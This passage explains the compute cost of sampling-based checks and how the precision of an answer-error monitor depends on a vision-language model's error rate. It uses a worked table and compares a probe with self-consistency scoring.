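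Mann and colleagues say that ten samples take ten times as much compute as a single answer. This is about right for long answers. For a one-word answer, most of the compute goes into processing the image and the question, which a system could do once and reuse for all ten samples. It could also read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly instead of sampling.

### How many flagged answers are real errors

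The share of a monitor's warnings that are false depends on the error rate e, the sensitivity s (the share of errors that the monitor flags) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of right answers that it flags):

share of flags that are real errors = e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)·f)

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of errors and 10% of right answers. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers.

| Error rate | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are real errors | Errors missed |
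|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 60 |

The same monitor is therefore much less efficient for a model that rarely makes mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer would have to check about seven flagged answers to find one error.

In the VRP results, the probe has an AUROC of 0.956 and self-consistency has an AUROC of 0.79. If the scores were normally distributed, the probe would catch roughly 87% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and self-consistency would catch roughly 44%. If 10% of all answers were wrong, about half of the answers flagged by the probe would actually be wrong, compared with about a third for self-consistency.

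These figures hold only while the threshold fits the data. If a change in the questions raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% and left the sensitivity at 80%, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong would fall from 47% to 23%. The monitor would still catch 80 errors in every 1,000 answers, but the number of answers to check would rise from 170 to 350.
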